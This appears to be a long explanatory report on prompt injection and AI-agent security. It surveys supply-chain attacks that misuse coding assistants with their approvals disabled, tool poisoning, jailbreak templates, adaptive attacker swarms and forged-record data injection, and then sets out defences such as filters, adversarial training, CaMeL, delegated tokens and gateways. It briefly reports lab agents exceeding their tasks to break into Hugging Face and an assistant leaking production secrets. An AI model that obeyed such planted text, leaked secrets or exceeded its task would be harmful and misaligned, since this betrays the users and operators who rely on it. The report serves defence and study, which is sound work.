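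The group mainly tampered with software that developers trust. Trend Micro's list of its attacks begins on 19 March with the GitHub Actions component of Trivy, a security scanner. Four days later the group used stolen tokens to compromise a similar component for KICS, another scanner, and then released malicious versions of the LiteLLM package. On 23 April it used npm tokens stolen through KICS to hijack the command-line tool of the password manager Bitwarden. The group could therefore use credentials from one victim to attack another. From 15 April, the Vect ransomware operation also published victims whose data Trend Micro's list connects to credentials stolen by TeamPCP.

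Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* describes the group's credential-stealing program, Dustmaker, which can take tokens from the memory of a GitHub Actions machine while a job is running. The group could use these tokens to publish altered packages that passed automated trust checks. Dustmaker also adds or changes files in the hidden folders that coding assistants keep inside a project, where developers rarely look. The group sells the AI credentials it collects to other criminals.

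GitGuardian, a company that searches for leaked credentials, examined malware from the Bitwarden attack. The malware looked for six coding assistants on the victim's machine, sent each one a friendly message asking for a one-word reply, and chose whichever answered first. It started Claude Code with approval prompts switched off so the developer wouldn't see them. The malware then added text to the file that runs whenever the developer opens a terminal.

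In June the group released a worm called Miasma, according to Phoenix Security, another security vendor. Miasma puts itself into the start-up hooks of 13 coding tools. These hooks are commands that a tool runs automatically at the start of each session, so the worm can run without tricking a model. Miasma also forges provenance signatures, the kind of record whose absence exposed the bad Cline release. Victims usually respond to a leaked token by revoking it first, but Miasma wipes the developer's machine if the stolen tokens are revoked before the machine is disconnected from the network.

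Most of these attacks ran code before involving an AI agent, whereas in LogJack and the Cline case the planted text came first and led to code running. UNC6780 usually got its code onto a machine through a tampered package, then used the coding assistant there to hide the code or help with the attack. By that point the attacker could already read the developer's files and keys. Filters for injected text could not have prevented the initial compromise, though they might have helped an AI scanner recognise the package.

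### Instructions inside agent components

Companies also install components made for agents, and these can contain malicious instructions from the start. An MCP server sends the agent a description of each of its tools, and in "tool poisoning" the publisher puts instructions for the agent in that description. A skill is a set of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. Help Net Security reports that in February 2026 the malware-checking service VirusTotal found skills for OpenClaw that looked like ordinary automation packages but contained backdoors and programs for stealing data.

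Ox Security examined 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026, covering npm, the Python registry PyPI, MCP servers and skills, according to Infosecurity Magazine's summary of the results. Of the MCP servers that Ox flagged as suspicious, 22% contained prompt injection or tool poisoning, and 16% contained code that runs as soon as someone installs or loads the component. Among flagged skills, the figures were 26% and 0%. A scanner that looks only for malicious code would therefore miss much of the problem.

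Ox's percentages are shares of the flagged components, and the summary doesn't say how many were flagged, so they don't show how likely a randomly chosen MCP server is to be malicious. Ox, which sells security products, also reports that 44% contained instructions to send data out, but a harmless skill that emails a weekly report would contain one too. None of these figures measure how many victims there were. An earlier scan by Snyk, another security vendor, found critical problems in 534 skills, or 13.4% of those it checked. Those problems include exposed passwords and other carelessness by honest developers, so the scan can't confirm Ox's figures.

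Ox's findings about who controls MCP servers depend less on judging intentions. Ox could identify an owner of the source code for only 70% of the servers, compared with 93% of npm packages. About 67% ran on the publisher's own machines, where a customer can't check which code is running or see when it changes. Ox also found that 82% were malicious in the first version it saw, presumably meaning 82% of the flagged servers. The waiting period that would have kept out the bad Cline release helps less with these, because it relies on someone noticing that a good package has turned bad.

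### Stolen credentials without planted text

An attacker who already has a credential can steal secrets without fooling an agent. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) reports that since 10 November 2026 somebody has used stolen GitHub credentials to push a secret-stealing program into tens of thousands of repositories. In more than 1,800 of them, the program ran and sent the attacker secrets from GitHub Actions and credentials for cloud accounts. A planted issue title can extract the same kinds of secret from a careless triage agent, but this attacker got them in bulk. Phoenix Security also attributes a May 2026 breach of GitHub itself to UNC6780. A poisoned code-editor extension on one developer's machine led to the theft of about 3,800 internal repositories.

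Agents give attackers more credentials to steal. Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (2026) summarises a study by Arrakis Security of thousands of agents in its customers' systems. About 76% of the enabled agents had not run for 60 days but still had their access, and 19% used keys that never expired and were written into their settings. Some of these agents may run only once a quarter. The company loses nothing by deleting the others and their keys, and doing so helps against both planted text and ordinary theft.

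The 2026 break-ins by AI laboratories' own agents during testing, such as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, began when the agents went beyond their assigned tasks, without an outsider planting text for them.

Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), published on 9 March, before most of these break-ins, argued that companies' most pressing problems with AI were rarely new attacks specific to AI. The later cases largely support this. Exposed servers, tampered packages and stolen tokens caused most of the confirmed damage, and all three were problems long before companies had agents.

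### Why successful attacks might stay hidden

Google's researchers acknowledge that the public web is the easiest place to look for planted text, but a company's support agent does most of its reading elsewhere. Outside researchers can't search the private mailboxes and ticket queues where attackers' messages arrive.

Searches for familiar phrases also tend to find the crudest attempts. The EchoLeak email never mentioned AI, and the log entry that worked on GPT-4o every time looked like a note about a standard procedure. Google's and Forcepoint's phrase searches might have missed either one. So the crude texts they found are poor evidence that skilled attackers aren't using better ones.

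The victim may not notice either. If the support agent follows a planted ticket and reads other customers' records, the database log shows the agent's usual account running a permitted query. An investigator could connect that query to the ticket only if the company had kept a record of the text in the agent's context window at the time. Even Cline's public build records didn't settle how the token was stolen. Companies that discover a breach often have reasons to keep quiet. According to the newsletter article on the December probing, people share stories of attacks on AI systems in private forums.

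Hidden attacks can't fully explain why so few cases have been reported. Security vendors would gain a great deal of attention from a confirmed case in which planted text led to serious damage at a named company, and firms like Mandiant investigate many breaches. During 2026 they published plenty about stolen tokens and tampered packages, but very little about agents that obeyed a stranger's email or ticket. Such attacks were most likely still uncommon, probably because criminals had easier ways to get the same credentials.

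## Stopping injected text at the model: filters, training and CaMeL

Criminals may use planted text more often if stolen tokens become harder to get. A company's first defence would then be the model itself, which may ignore the planted instructions. Researchers have measured how often models ignore them, and have tried to make the attacks fail more often with filters, training and a different agent design.

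### How often models give in

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition that the security company Gray Swan AI ran with the UK AI Security Institute and several laboratories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta. The competition had 41 scenarios, such as an assistant checking a user's email, each with one place where an outsider could plausibly put text. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out a specified harmful action and then gave the user no sign of it. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 attempts (roughly 3%) succeeded.

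The attack success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants successfully attacked Gemini in all 37 scenarios in the final results and Opus in 13. Attacks that worked on Opus also worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, while those that worked on the weakest models almost never worked on Opus. One template, describing the model as inside a simulation with a control panel, succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models with only small changes.

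Participants could read the conversation up to the planted text, knew the exact action they had to cause, and could see the agent's response before deciding whether to rewrite the text. Somebody who files a support ticket sees at most the reply. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their figures as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. That bound doesn't cover a customer who exchanges several messages with a support agent.

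Those models are now about a year old. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind report that fewer than 1% of the attacks saved from the competition work on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. To find out whether the problem was solved, they built a stronger attacker from sixteen AI agents that write candidate texts, try them on the target, and share notes and their best results. The agents had up to 320 tries at each of 100 scenarios, and succeeded if the target made one particular tool call unrelated to the user's request.

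| Target model | Scenarios in which it resisted 150 tries | Scenarios in which it resisted all tries |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1% | 1% |

The attacking agents in this table ran on Gemini 4 Argon. When they ran on one of the weaker Flash models instead, Argon resisted 150 attempts in every scenario. A test with a weak attacker can therefore make a model look safe, and a model that is safe today may not stay safe once attackers get better models.

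The team switched off Google's protections outside the model. The planted requests were also harmless, such as logging a blood-pressure reading while the user was booking a tutor, so a model that recognises harm might refuse more often in a real attack. But the team argues, much as Chu does, that steps which each look harmless can add up to real damage.

### What a low rate adds up to

The competition's percentages are for single attempts, while Google DeepMind's are for many attempts at the same scenario. If each attempt has the same chance of success, p, and attempts don't affect one another, then the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

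```
1 − (1 − p)^n
```

If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one of a hundred independent attempts succeeds is about 87% (1 − 0.98^100). At the 0.5% rate measured for Opus, the chance is about 39% over a hundred attempts and about 92% over five hundred.

Real attempts affect one another, or at least share the same obstacles. Participants made about 12,000 attempts against Opus. With attempts spread evenly and an independent 0.5% chance of success for each, they would have broken about 30 of the 37 scenarios. They broke 13, so the successes were concentrated in some scenarios and the rest were much harder to break than average. In the extreme case, a 2% average success rate could come from one scenario in fifty where every attempt succeeds, and a hundred attempts at any other scenario would all fail.

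Attackers can also learn from each attempt, keeping what nearly worked and dropping wording that the model flagged, as Google DeepMind's agents did. Once they have a text that works, they can send it to other companies that use the same product, though even successful texts from the competition often failed when the organisers ran them again. The 87% illustrates how quickly small risks accumulate, but a company can't use it to forecast its own risk.

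### Filters and warnings

A company that can't retrain its model can add defenses around it. Spotlighting marks retrieved content to indicate its source, and sandwiching repeats the user's request after the content. Both depend on the model following instructions. A filter screens each piece of content before the agent reads it.

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these on AgentDojo, a public test bed in which agents do everyday tasks with simulated email, chat, banking and travel tools. The results below are averages over five kinds of prewritten attack on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The last two rows are for methods explained later.

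| Protection | Attacks that succeeded | User's task completed under attack | User's task completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 44.5% | 61.9% |
| Spotlighting | 29.1% | 43.3% | 57.7% |
| Sandwiching | 17.1% | 49.1% | 60.8% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 10.3% | 25.5% | 63.9% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 3.3% | 33.8% | 63.9% |
| CaMeL | 1.7% | 37.1% | 57.7% |
| PIPETTE (training) | 0.5% | 57.9% | 65.0% |

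PromptGuard's average combines very different results for different types of attack. No attacks that told the agent to ignore its previous instructions succeeded, but 31% of those that used knowledge of the agent's tools did. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) explains that such filters learn from a fixed set of attack templates and can miss patterns outside it, as the LogJack results had suggested.

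Filters also throw out useful information. When PromptGuard flags an email, the agent loses the entire email, including the part the user needed. As a result, the agent finished only a quarter of its users' tasks under attack, though it was harder to hijack than an unprotected agent.

All the attacks in this comparison were written in advance. An adaptive attacker revises the text after seeing how the agent responds. Attackers can automate this with two more models, one that rewrites the text and one that scores how close the agent came to the forbidden action. Kurakin and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Milad Nasr and others in which adaptive attacks got past twelve published defences, raising success rates from nearly zero to over 90%. The defences had looked strong because their inventors had tested them only against fixed attacks.

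### Training a model on attacks

Adversarial training aims to make the model itself harder to mislead. The developer runs an automated attack tool against the agent, collects the texts that mislead it, and trains the model to complete the user's task even when those texts are present. If a user asks for a summary of ten emails and one contains an injection, the agent should still summarise the other nine rather than refuse the task.

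In its full form, this means attacking the latest version of the model at every step of training, so that the attacks keep up with the defence. *SecPO* (2026) says that this takes an extreme amount of computation for language models, because the search for a sequence of words that works is slow, and that nobody had reported success with it against prompt injection. But Kurakin and colleagues mention GPT-Red, a system that trains a defender through self-play against an attacking model, which sounds close to the full version. Methods that need less computation collect the attacks once, from the model as it was before this training, and train on those.

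Training of this kind works well against old attacks. OpenAI trained its open model GPT-OSS-20B to rank instructions from operators and users above text from tools, but in tests by He and colleagues, an adaptive search broke the model on 37 of 40 AgentDojo tasks. The competition included SecAlign-70B, which Meta's researchers had trained to resist injection. It was one of a group of open models that were generally less robust than the Claude and GPT models.

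Badly designed training also makes agents give up too easily. In one trial by He and colleagues, with no attack present, a small Llama model completed 40% of its users' tasks before training and 15% afterwards. An agent that stops whenever a document contains a command is little use to a support team, because customers' tickets are full of requests.

### The larger pile of attacks

He et al. tested whether more successful attacks make better training material, using two published attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith. Each tool attacked two small models on 560 practice tasks. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 69% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and produced 4,282.

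The researchers then trained each model on each collection in two ways. In imitation training, the model learns to copy what it did when no attack was present. In reinforcement learning, it tries the tasks and gets a reward if it finishes the user's task without carrying out the attacker's. They then tested the models on 40 tasks from AgentDojo, using three attacks that the models hadn't seen in training. The table gives the number of tasks on which the most successful attack worked.

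| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's larger collection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 |
| Llama, reinforcement learning | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Llama, imitation | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| Qwen, imitation | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 |

The larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four set-ups, but only one difference is large. The others amount to one or two tasks. For Llama, the collections were also nearly the same size (1,783 and 1,671 attacks), so those results are little evidence about the effect of size. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* adds that the team had picked the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against an unprotected Qwen model. The study is fairly good evidence that a larger collection doesn't guarantee a better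 defence, but weak evidence that it usually gives a worse one.

He and colleagues think the cause is repetition. Once an attack tool finds a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, it can collect rewards by reusing it on other tasks. Both tools have features meant to encourage variety, but these measure differences in wording, so RL-Hammer met its requirement by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

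Their own system, PIPETTE, tries to count tricks instead. A language model describes how each successful attack redirected the agent, without the names and numbers specific to the task. The software condenses these descriptions into a list of basic strategies, and another model judges how fully the list explains each new attack, on a scale from 0 to 1. The attack tool then gets an extra reward for

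```
success × (1 − how fully known strategies explain the attack)
```

PIPETTE gives no reward for an attack that fails, however original, and almost none for a reworded old trick. It rebuilds its list of known tricks as it runs, so repeating a new trick soon brings almost no reward.

The training half of PIPETTE teaches the agent to check the latest tool output for instructions before it acts, and to check whether each planned call serves the user's request. Training also scores individual words of the agent's output by comparing how likely the model would be to write each one if told to ignore the planted text and if told to obey it. Words that are more likely when the model is told to ignore the text earn a higher reward.

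Agents trained this way resisted almost all prewritten attacks, and attacks that could adapt over about 250 tries succeeded on at most 10% of the 40 tasks on the three models tested. The agents also completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. These results are impressive, but the attacks came from a model with only four billion parameters, and Google DeepMind's experiment shows that a stronger attacker can change such results considerably. PIPETTE's collections were also the largest, so variety alone may not explain the improvement.

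### False data without instructions

Filters and training both mainly target text that contains instructions for the agent. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that falsifies facts the agent relies on, such as who sent a message, without including any instructions. The agent then does the wrong thing while trying to carry out its user's request.

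When an agent fetches a user's emails, the mail software returns each one as a record with a sender, a subject and a body, separated by quotation marks and brackets. The mail service fills in the sender, but whoever wrote the email controls the body. In an agent data injection, an attacker writes text in the body that looks like the end of this record and the start of another, with a colleague named as the sender. The mail software marks quotation marks in the body as ordinary characters, so a conventional program would still find one email. A language model doesn't apply such rules strictly and may treat the record as two emails.

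Six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all released in 2025, accepted such false details in 31% to 43% of tests with records of this kind. Imitating the separators with curly quotation marks or even dollar signs worked about as well as using the real ones, so a company can't solve the problem by removing a few characters. When Choi and colleagues removed a wide range of characters, the attacks mostly failed, but the models also lost web addresses and file paths that they needed.

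The attack worked in tests on real products. In one case, a developer asked a coding agent to apply the fix that a project's maintainer had suggested in a GitHub issue. A stranger had posted a comment that included a fake second comment, in the maintainer's name, containing a command. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI all took the fake comment to be the maintainer's. They asked for approval before running the command, but presented it as the maintainer's fix, which the developer had asked for. In another case, a proposed code change came with a fake record of a review step, and the agents merged the change without reading the real code.

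On AgentDojo, 0.2% of the benchmark's existing instruction attacks succeeded against an agent running GPT-5.2 with no added protection, compared with 49.1% of the new data attacks. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 filter detected none of the 108 data attacks. A second product, which checks whether an agent's actions fit the user's request, missed 94 of them because the actions did fit.

Software can block some attacks by adding an unpredictable code to each field name, so that an outsider can't forge a convincing field. OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas browser gives the buttons on a page random identifiers, and the researchers failed to make it click the wrong button. Adding random codes to AgentDojo's records reduced the attack success rate from 49.1% to 28.7% with little loss of usefulness. Most of the attacks that still worked added a false item to a list, such as an invented payment in a total, where the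 agent didn't need to look up a particular field.

### CaMeL: planning before reading

The defences so far leave one model to read a stranger's text and decide what to do next. In 2025 Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, mostly at Google, proposed a system called CaMeL that separates the two jobs. It builds on Willison's earlier "dual LLM" idea, in which one model has tools but never sees untrusted text, and another reads untrusted text but has no tools. *CaMeLoT* (2026) gives a clear account of how it works:

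1. The privileged model receives the user's request and writes a plan for the whole task as a short program. It hasn't seen any retrieved content, so a stranger can't influence the plan.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line and makes the tool calls.
3. Where the plan needs information from free text, the interpreter sends that text to the quarantined model, which returns a value such as a date or a short answer.
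4. The interpreter stores each value with a record of where it came from and who may read it. A value made from other values inherits their records.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks a policy, which looks at the tool, the values going into it and their records, and then allows or denies the call.

Steps 4 and 5 are the information-flow control that could have stopped the delegation between ServiceNow's agents. They matter because separating the models protects only the choice of tools, so an attacker who can't add a step to the plan may still be able to change the values its steps use.

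### One ticket through CaMeL

Suppose the engineer asks the support agent to find out which file format the customer in ticket 4127 is trying to export, compare it with the account's settings, and reply. The privileged model might write this plan, shown here in simplified form:

```
ticket   = read_ticket(4127)
format   = ask_reader("Which file format is it?", ticket.text)
settings = get_export_settings(ticket.account)
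answer   = ask_reader("Do the settings allow it?", format, settings)
post_reply(4127, answer)
```

The function ask_reader calls the quarantined model. The interpreter keeps the following records:

| Value | Where it came from | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| ticket.account | The ticket system | Staff and this customer |
| format | The customer's own text | Staff and this customer |
| settings | The customer database | Staff and this customer |
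| answer | The customer's text and the database | Staff and this customer |

The policy for post_reply requires everyone who can see the ticket to have the right to read every value in the reply. Here they do, so the interpreter posts the reply.

If the ticket contains the attacker's paragraph asking for other customers' records, the quarantined model may try to obey it, but it can't query the database and hasn't been given those records. It might return a nonsensical file format, and the customer would then get a nonsensical reply.

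A less careful plan could take the account name from the ticket's text, where the attacker could name another company. The interpreter would then fetch that company's settings. But it would record that only staff and that company may read them, so the policy would block the reply. A better policy would block the database query itself, because the account name came from a stranger's text.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) proves that the records are essential in small formal models of such agents. Without records, the quarantined model can quote private notes in a reply that the plan then sends. The records stop every forbidden reply from going out, whatever the quarantined model does. The proof also shows that a refusal leaks the private information if the attacker can see the contents of the refused request, so a system should report at most which tool it refused to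 use.

### What CaMeL costs

Independent tests of CaMeL on AgentDojo give quite different impressions of it. In He and colleagues' comparison, CaMeL cut the attack success rate on the Qwen model from 33.3% to 1.7%, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell only from 61.9% to 57.7%. On a small Llama model, the agent completed slightly more ordinary tasks with CaMeL than without it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) likewise describes the loss of usefulness as comparatively modest.

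CaMeL had a much greater drawback when Choi and colleagues used it against false data. They tested three versions with GPT-5.2. With the two models separated but no policies, 25.0% of the attacks succeeded, because the quarantined model extracted false values and the plan used them. The normal version, which has policies, was only slightly better, at 23.1%. The researchers traced this to a programming error that made the software lose the record of a value's source when the quarantined model extracted the value from untrusted text.

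The strict version stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 36.5% of ordinary tasks, compared with 86.5% for an unprotected agent. Strict mode also tracks indirect influence. If a plan says to alert the engineer on duty when a ticket is urgent, strict mode treats the alert as influenced by the customer's text, even if the alert contains none of it, and a cautious policy may then forbid the alert. Choi and colleagues had also extended the policies to cover the agent's final answer, which the original version did not check in the same way. How many ordinary tasks an agent loses under CaMeL therefore depends mainly on how much influence from strangers the company will accept.

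CaMeL is also slow. *ToolFence* (2026) found it significantly slower than filters or added warnings, because it has to write a program, run it and call a second model. Someone has to write a policy for every tool that can do harm, and update that policy when the tool changes.

Other researchers have tried to improve the design. *CaMeLoT* adds rules about the order of events, such as requiring an approval before a payment, and software can check these rules before the plan runs. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* extends the approach to groups of agents, so that an injection stored in a database can't pass from one agent to the next. Its researchers expect the loss of usefulness to shrink as models get better at writing plans. That seems likely where the loss comes from mistakes in the program, but not where it comes from a policy forbidding a call.

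### FIDES, design patterns and the Rule of Two

Microsoft's FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), keeps similar records but doesn't require a complete plan in advance. The main model still chooses one step at a time, which suits tasks that are hard to plan from the start. The software can hide an untrusted result from the model by putting it in a named variable, which the model can pass to a tool without reading. If the model needs to read the content, the software marks everything that follows as influenced by it and restricts later calls. The paper reports a modest loss of usefulness on AgentDojo, based on Microsoft's own test of its system.

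Companies can also apply the same principle with simpler software. In 2025, Luca Beurer-Kellner and colleagues collected six design patterns meant to stop untrusted text that an agent has read from triggering an important action. In the simplest, the model only picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results. In another, a separate model reads each document and returns a narrow answer, such as yes or no, so that one hostile document can't affect how the agent handles the others. The list also includes Dual LLM and CaMeL's method of writing a program first. These patterns make agents less flexible in exchange for protection, and a company can choose a different one for each task. Dziemian and colleagues recommend such designs because every model in their competition was vulnerable to some attacks.

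Meta's Rule of Two, from October 2025, is even easier to apply. Within one session, an agent working without supervision should have at most two of these three properties: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, a person should supervise it. The rule resembles Willison's test for data theft, but it also covers agents that could delete or alter records. The support agent has all three, so Meta's rule would require supervising it or splitting it into smaller agents. Unlike CaMeL and FIDES, the rule doesn't track individual values, and whether an agent meets it depends largely on what the company counts as sensitive.

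### Where the separation breaks down

CaMeL would struggle with the engineer's original request to look at a ticket and fix the problem if possible. Nobody can write the plan before knowing what the ticket says, and the next step might be a database query, a look at the logs or a change to the code. A company could have the privileged model plan again after each discovery, but then the customer's text would influence the plan. Alternatively, the company could write a fixed procedure for each common fault and let the quarantined model choose among them. An attacker could then trigger the wrong procedure but not invent a new one. Unusual faults would go to an engineer.

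A policy can also be wrong. Choi and colleagues tested Progent, which limits each tool call by rules, and 22.2% of the false-data attacks still succeeded because the rules didn't cover the values the attacker had changed. Rules strict enough to cover everything tend to block ordinary work. The people who write the rules have to know which fields strangers can influence. Even correct rules fail if the records are wrong, as the error in CaMeL's normal version shows.

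Many designs refer the decision to a person when a rule blocks a call or a task needs more freedom. This works only if the person can judge the request. In Choi and colleagues' tests, Anthropic's browser agent asked for permission to click an element on the page without saying which one. Their checking product referred 14 attacks to a person and gave the right reason for one of them. People also tire of such requests, as Supabase warned. They would probably make better decisions if they were asked rarely and shown where each value came from.

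A record of where a statement came from cannot show whether it is true. If the engineer asks for a summary of a ticket, the attacker can write a false account of the fault, and CaMeL will include it in the summary while following the plan correctly. The engineer at least knows that the account comes from a customer. A false statement is more dangerous when it leads to an action, as with the planted diagnoses in the AIOps experiments. A policy can stop an agent from acting on the customer's account of a fault, but for some tasks no other information is available.

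Today's products rely mostly on trained models and filters, along with smaller measures such as the random identifiers in ChatGPT Atlas. The public test results for CaMeL and FIDES come from simulated offices, and the studies by He, Choi and their colleagues don't report any company using either system in production. So when a company buys an agent, a single model will usually still read strangers' text and choose the next action.

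## Keeping credentials away from the agent: KedgeFlow and action gateways

No filter or training method has made a model ignore planted text every time, so a company may prefer to assume that its agent is already doing what an attacker wants, and limit what the attacker can do with it. An attacker could do a lot with the imaginary company's support agent, because it can use a database account, a repository token and a cloud role. An action gateway holds these credentials instead of the agent and uses them only for actions it has checked.

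### Three conditions for containing a hostile agent

*KedgeFlow* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a gateway designed to protect systems even when an attacker fully controls what the agent asks for. The attacker can choose the action and its target, reuse old permissions, and forge statements of approval. Three conditions must hold for a protected system to stay safe.

The agent must not have, or be able to find, any credential that works on the system. Goel (2026), in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, put secrets in the environment variables of an agent running on GPT-5.1, and the agent accessed them in all ten runs. This also happens without an attacker. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets': An AI agent confessed to its own data leak* describes a coding assistant that needed one access token from a settings file. The file also held production passwords, and the assistant read the whole file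 in each of ten sessions over three weeks, sending the contents to an outside AI service each time. When a fresh copy of the project lacked the file, the assistant printed every environment variable on the computer.

Every route to the system must also pass through the check. According to He and Yu, the routes a company has to find and restrict include programming interfaces, shell credentials, remote sessions, sub-agents, administrators' tools and inherited tokens. A check inside the agent's software isn't enough, because a hostile agent may be able to get around it.

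Finally, the gateway has to get approvals from somewhere the agent can't write to, such as a manager's own login to an approval page. The agent's login shows which program sent a request, but not that anybody approved it. The gateway can't rely on the request for this either, because if a planted ticket claims that a manager has approved a change, the agent may repeat the claim in its request.

### A token for one user, one agent and one target

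Many agents use a single service account for all their users. Goel points out that an employee who can't open a code repository, or an attacker who has stolen that employee's login, may still be able to get its contents by asking the agent. The repository's logs would show only the agent's account. In a survey mentioned in the SANS Institute's *AI Beyond Prompts* (2026), 74% of organisations already ran agents that need their own credentials, which suggests the problem is widespread.

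The alternative is delegated identity, in which each request carries a short-lived token naming the user, the agent and the target. *RFC 8693* defines a standard way to obtain such tokens, called token exchange. It extends OAuth 2.0, the system behind most "allow this app to access your account" pages. Suppose the company puts a gateway between the support agent and the customer database, and an engineer asks the agent to check a customer's export settings.

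1. The engineer logs in. The company's authorization server, which issues its tokens, gives her software a token that identifies her. A field called "may_act" can name the support agent as allowed to act for her.
2. The agent asks for the export settings. The gateway receives the request together with the engineer's token.
3. The gateway sends the authorization server the engineer's token as the "subject token" and a token identifying the agent as the "actor token". It also names the target system and the access it wants, which is called the scope.
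4. The server verifies the gateway's login and both tokens. It checks that the agent may act for this engineer and that company policy allows the request, then issues a new token.
5. The gateway presents the new token to the database service, which returns the settings. The gateway passes the settings to the agent but keeps the token.

In simplified form, the new token contains the following:

```
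subject:  engineer@company.example
actor:    support-agent
audience: customer-database
scope:    read-export-settings
expires:  in 60 seconds
```

The standard has no field for the purpose of a request. The scope comes closest, but each service decides what its scopes mean, and a scope called "read-customers" might cover every customer in the database.

The actor token is optional. If the gateway sends only the engineer's token, the new token identifies only her, and the database can't distinguish the agent's queries from hers. Jones and colleagues call this impersonation, and they call it delegation when the new token identifies both the engineer and the agent. A company needs delegation if it wants to know afterwards whether a person or an agent ran a query.

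Exchanging a token doesn't cancel the old one. Revoking the engineer's token later doesn't necessarily cancel the new one either, which is a good reason for the new token to expire within a minute. Jones and colleagues also warn that unless the authorization server authenticates whoever requests an exchange, anyone holding one stolen token could trade it for others.

The gateway should make the exchange because an attacker who controls the agent can use any token the agent holds until it expires. An agent's cloud role applies to everything the agent does, so AWS recommends that the agent request narrower temporary credentials for each tool. This limits accidents, but a hostile agent still holds the role and could use it instead.

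Delegated identity alone would not have stopped the attack on ServiceNow. The token would have named the administrator, who was allowed to read the private ticket, rather than the stranger who planted the text. A token can list the earlier agents in a chain of delegation, but Jones and colleagues forbid using those entries to decide access. Limiting the token's scope to the ticket under review would have helped.

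MCP doesn't require any of this. The US National Security Agency's guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), notes that authorization is optional in MCP and that the core specification has no binding rules on when tokens expire or how to revoke them. Even when companies do use delegated tokens, different products can represent the agent differently. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposed a common format in April, but it is still a draft.

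### Default deny in one rule

A valid token tells the gateway who is asking and for which system. The gateway still has to decide whether to allow the particular action. It can leave this to a policy engine, a program that takes a description of a request, compares it with written rules, and returns "allow" or "deny". Two open-source examples are Cedar, which comes from Amazon, and Open Policy Agent. This is a shortened version of a Cedar rule in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*:

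```
permit(
  principal is User,
  action == "process_refund",
  resource == refund_gateway
) when {
  principal.username == "John" &&
  context.input.amount < 500
};
```

The rule lets John issue refunds of less than $500. His name comes from the login token and the amount from the tool call, so the reasons the agent gives can't affect the decision. Cedar denies every request that no rule permits, which is called default deny, so it needs no separate rules to block larger refunds or refunds by other people. A company can also write "forbid" rules, and one matching forbid rule overrides all permits.

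The documentation describes this rule as a limit of "$500 or less", but the condition is "less than 500", so John can't refund exactly $500. This mistake is harmless, but the opposite mistake would allow a refund that the company meant to block. Amazon's gateway can also generate rules from plain-language descriptions, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). Somebody should still read the generated rules, ideally checking what happens at the limits.

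Cedar's decision depends only on the current request and the information supplied with it. If John's agent followed a planted ticket and issued a hundred refunds of $499, each one would satisfy the rule. To prevent this, the gateway has to record which permissions the agent has already used.

### From approval to action in KedgeFlow

KedgeFlow, published in October 2026 by He and Yu of the OpenKedge project, keeps such a record and ties each permission to one exact action. Their example is an agent that maintains a cluster, a group of servers that share work. Draining a server, or node, takes it out of service.

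Suppose somebody approves draining a test node. If one program records the approval and another carries out the action, the agent may be able to swap in the name of a production database node when it presents the approval. Two copies of the agent could also present the approval at the same moment and both be allowed to act. If a response gets lost on the network, the agent may repeat an action that already worked. The NSA notes that MCP leaves it to each implementation to make such repetition safe.

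KedgeFlow is meant to prevent all three problems, using these steps:

1. **Proposal.** The agent asks to drain the test node. Its software records the action, the node and the node's expected version, and the request can't change after that.
2. **Admission.** A controller outside the agent compares the request with company policy and with evidence, such as monitoring data or a person's review. Claims in the agent's own text don't count as approval.
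3. **Grant.** If the request passes, the controller issues a signed permission for that action on that node, with an expiry time.
4. **Claim.** The agent sends the grant and its request to the gateway. The gateway verifies the sender and the signature, checks that the request matches the grant, and marks the permission as used.
5. **Credential exchange.** The gateway obtains a credential for the target system, much as in the token exchange above. The agent never receives it.
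6. **Dispatch.** The gateway checks that the policy hasn't changed in the meantime, then sends a fixed command to the target. The target rejects the command if the node's version is no longer the expected one.

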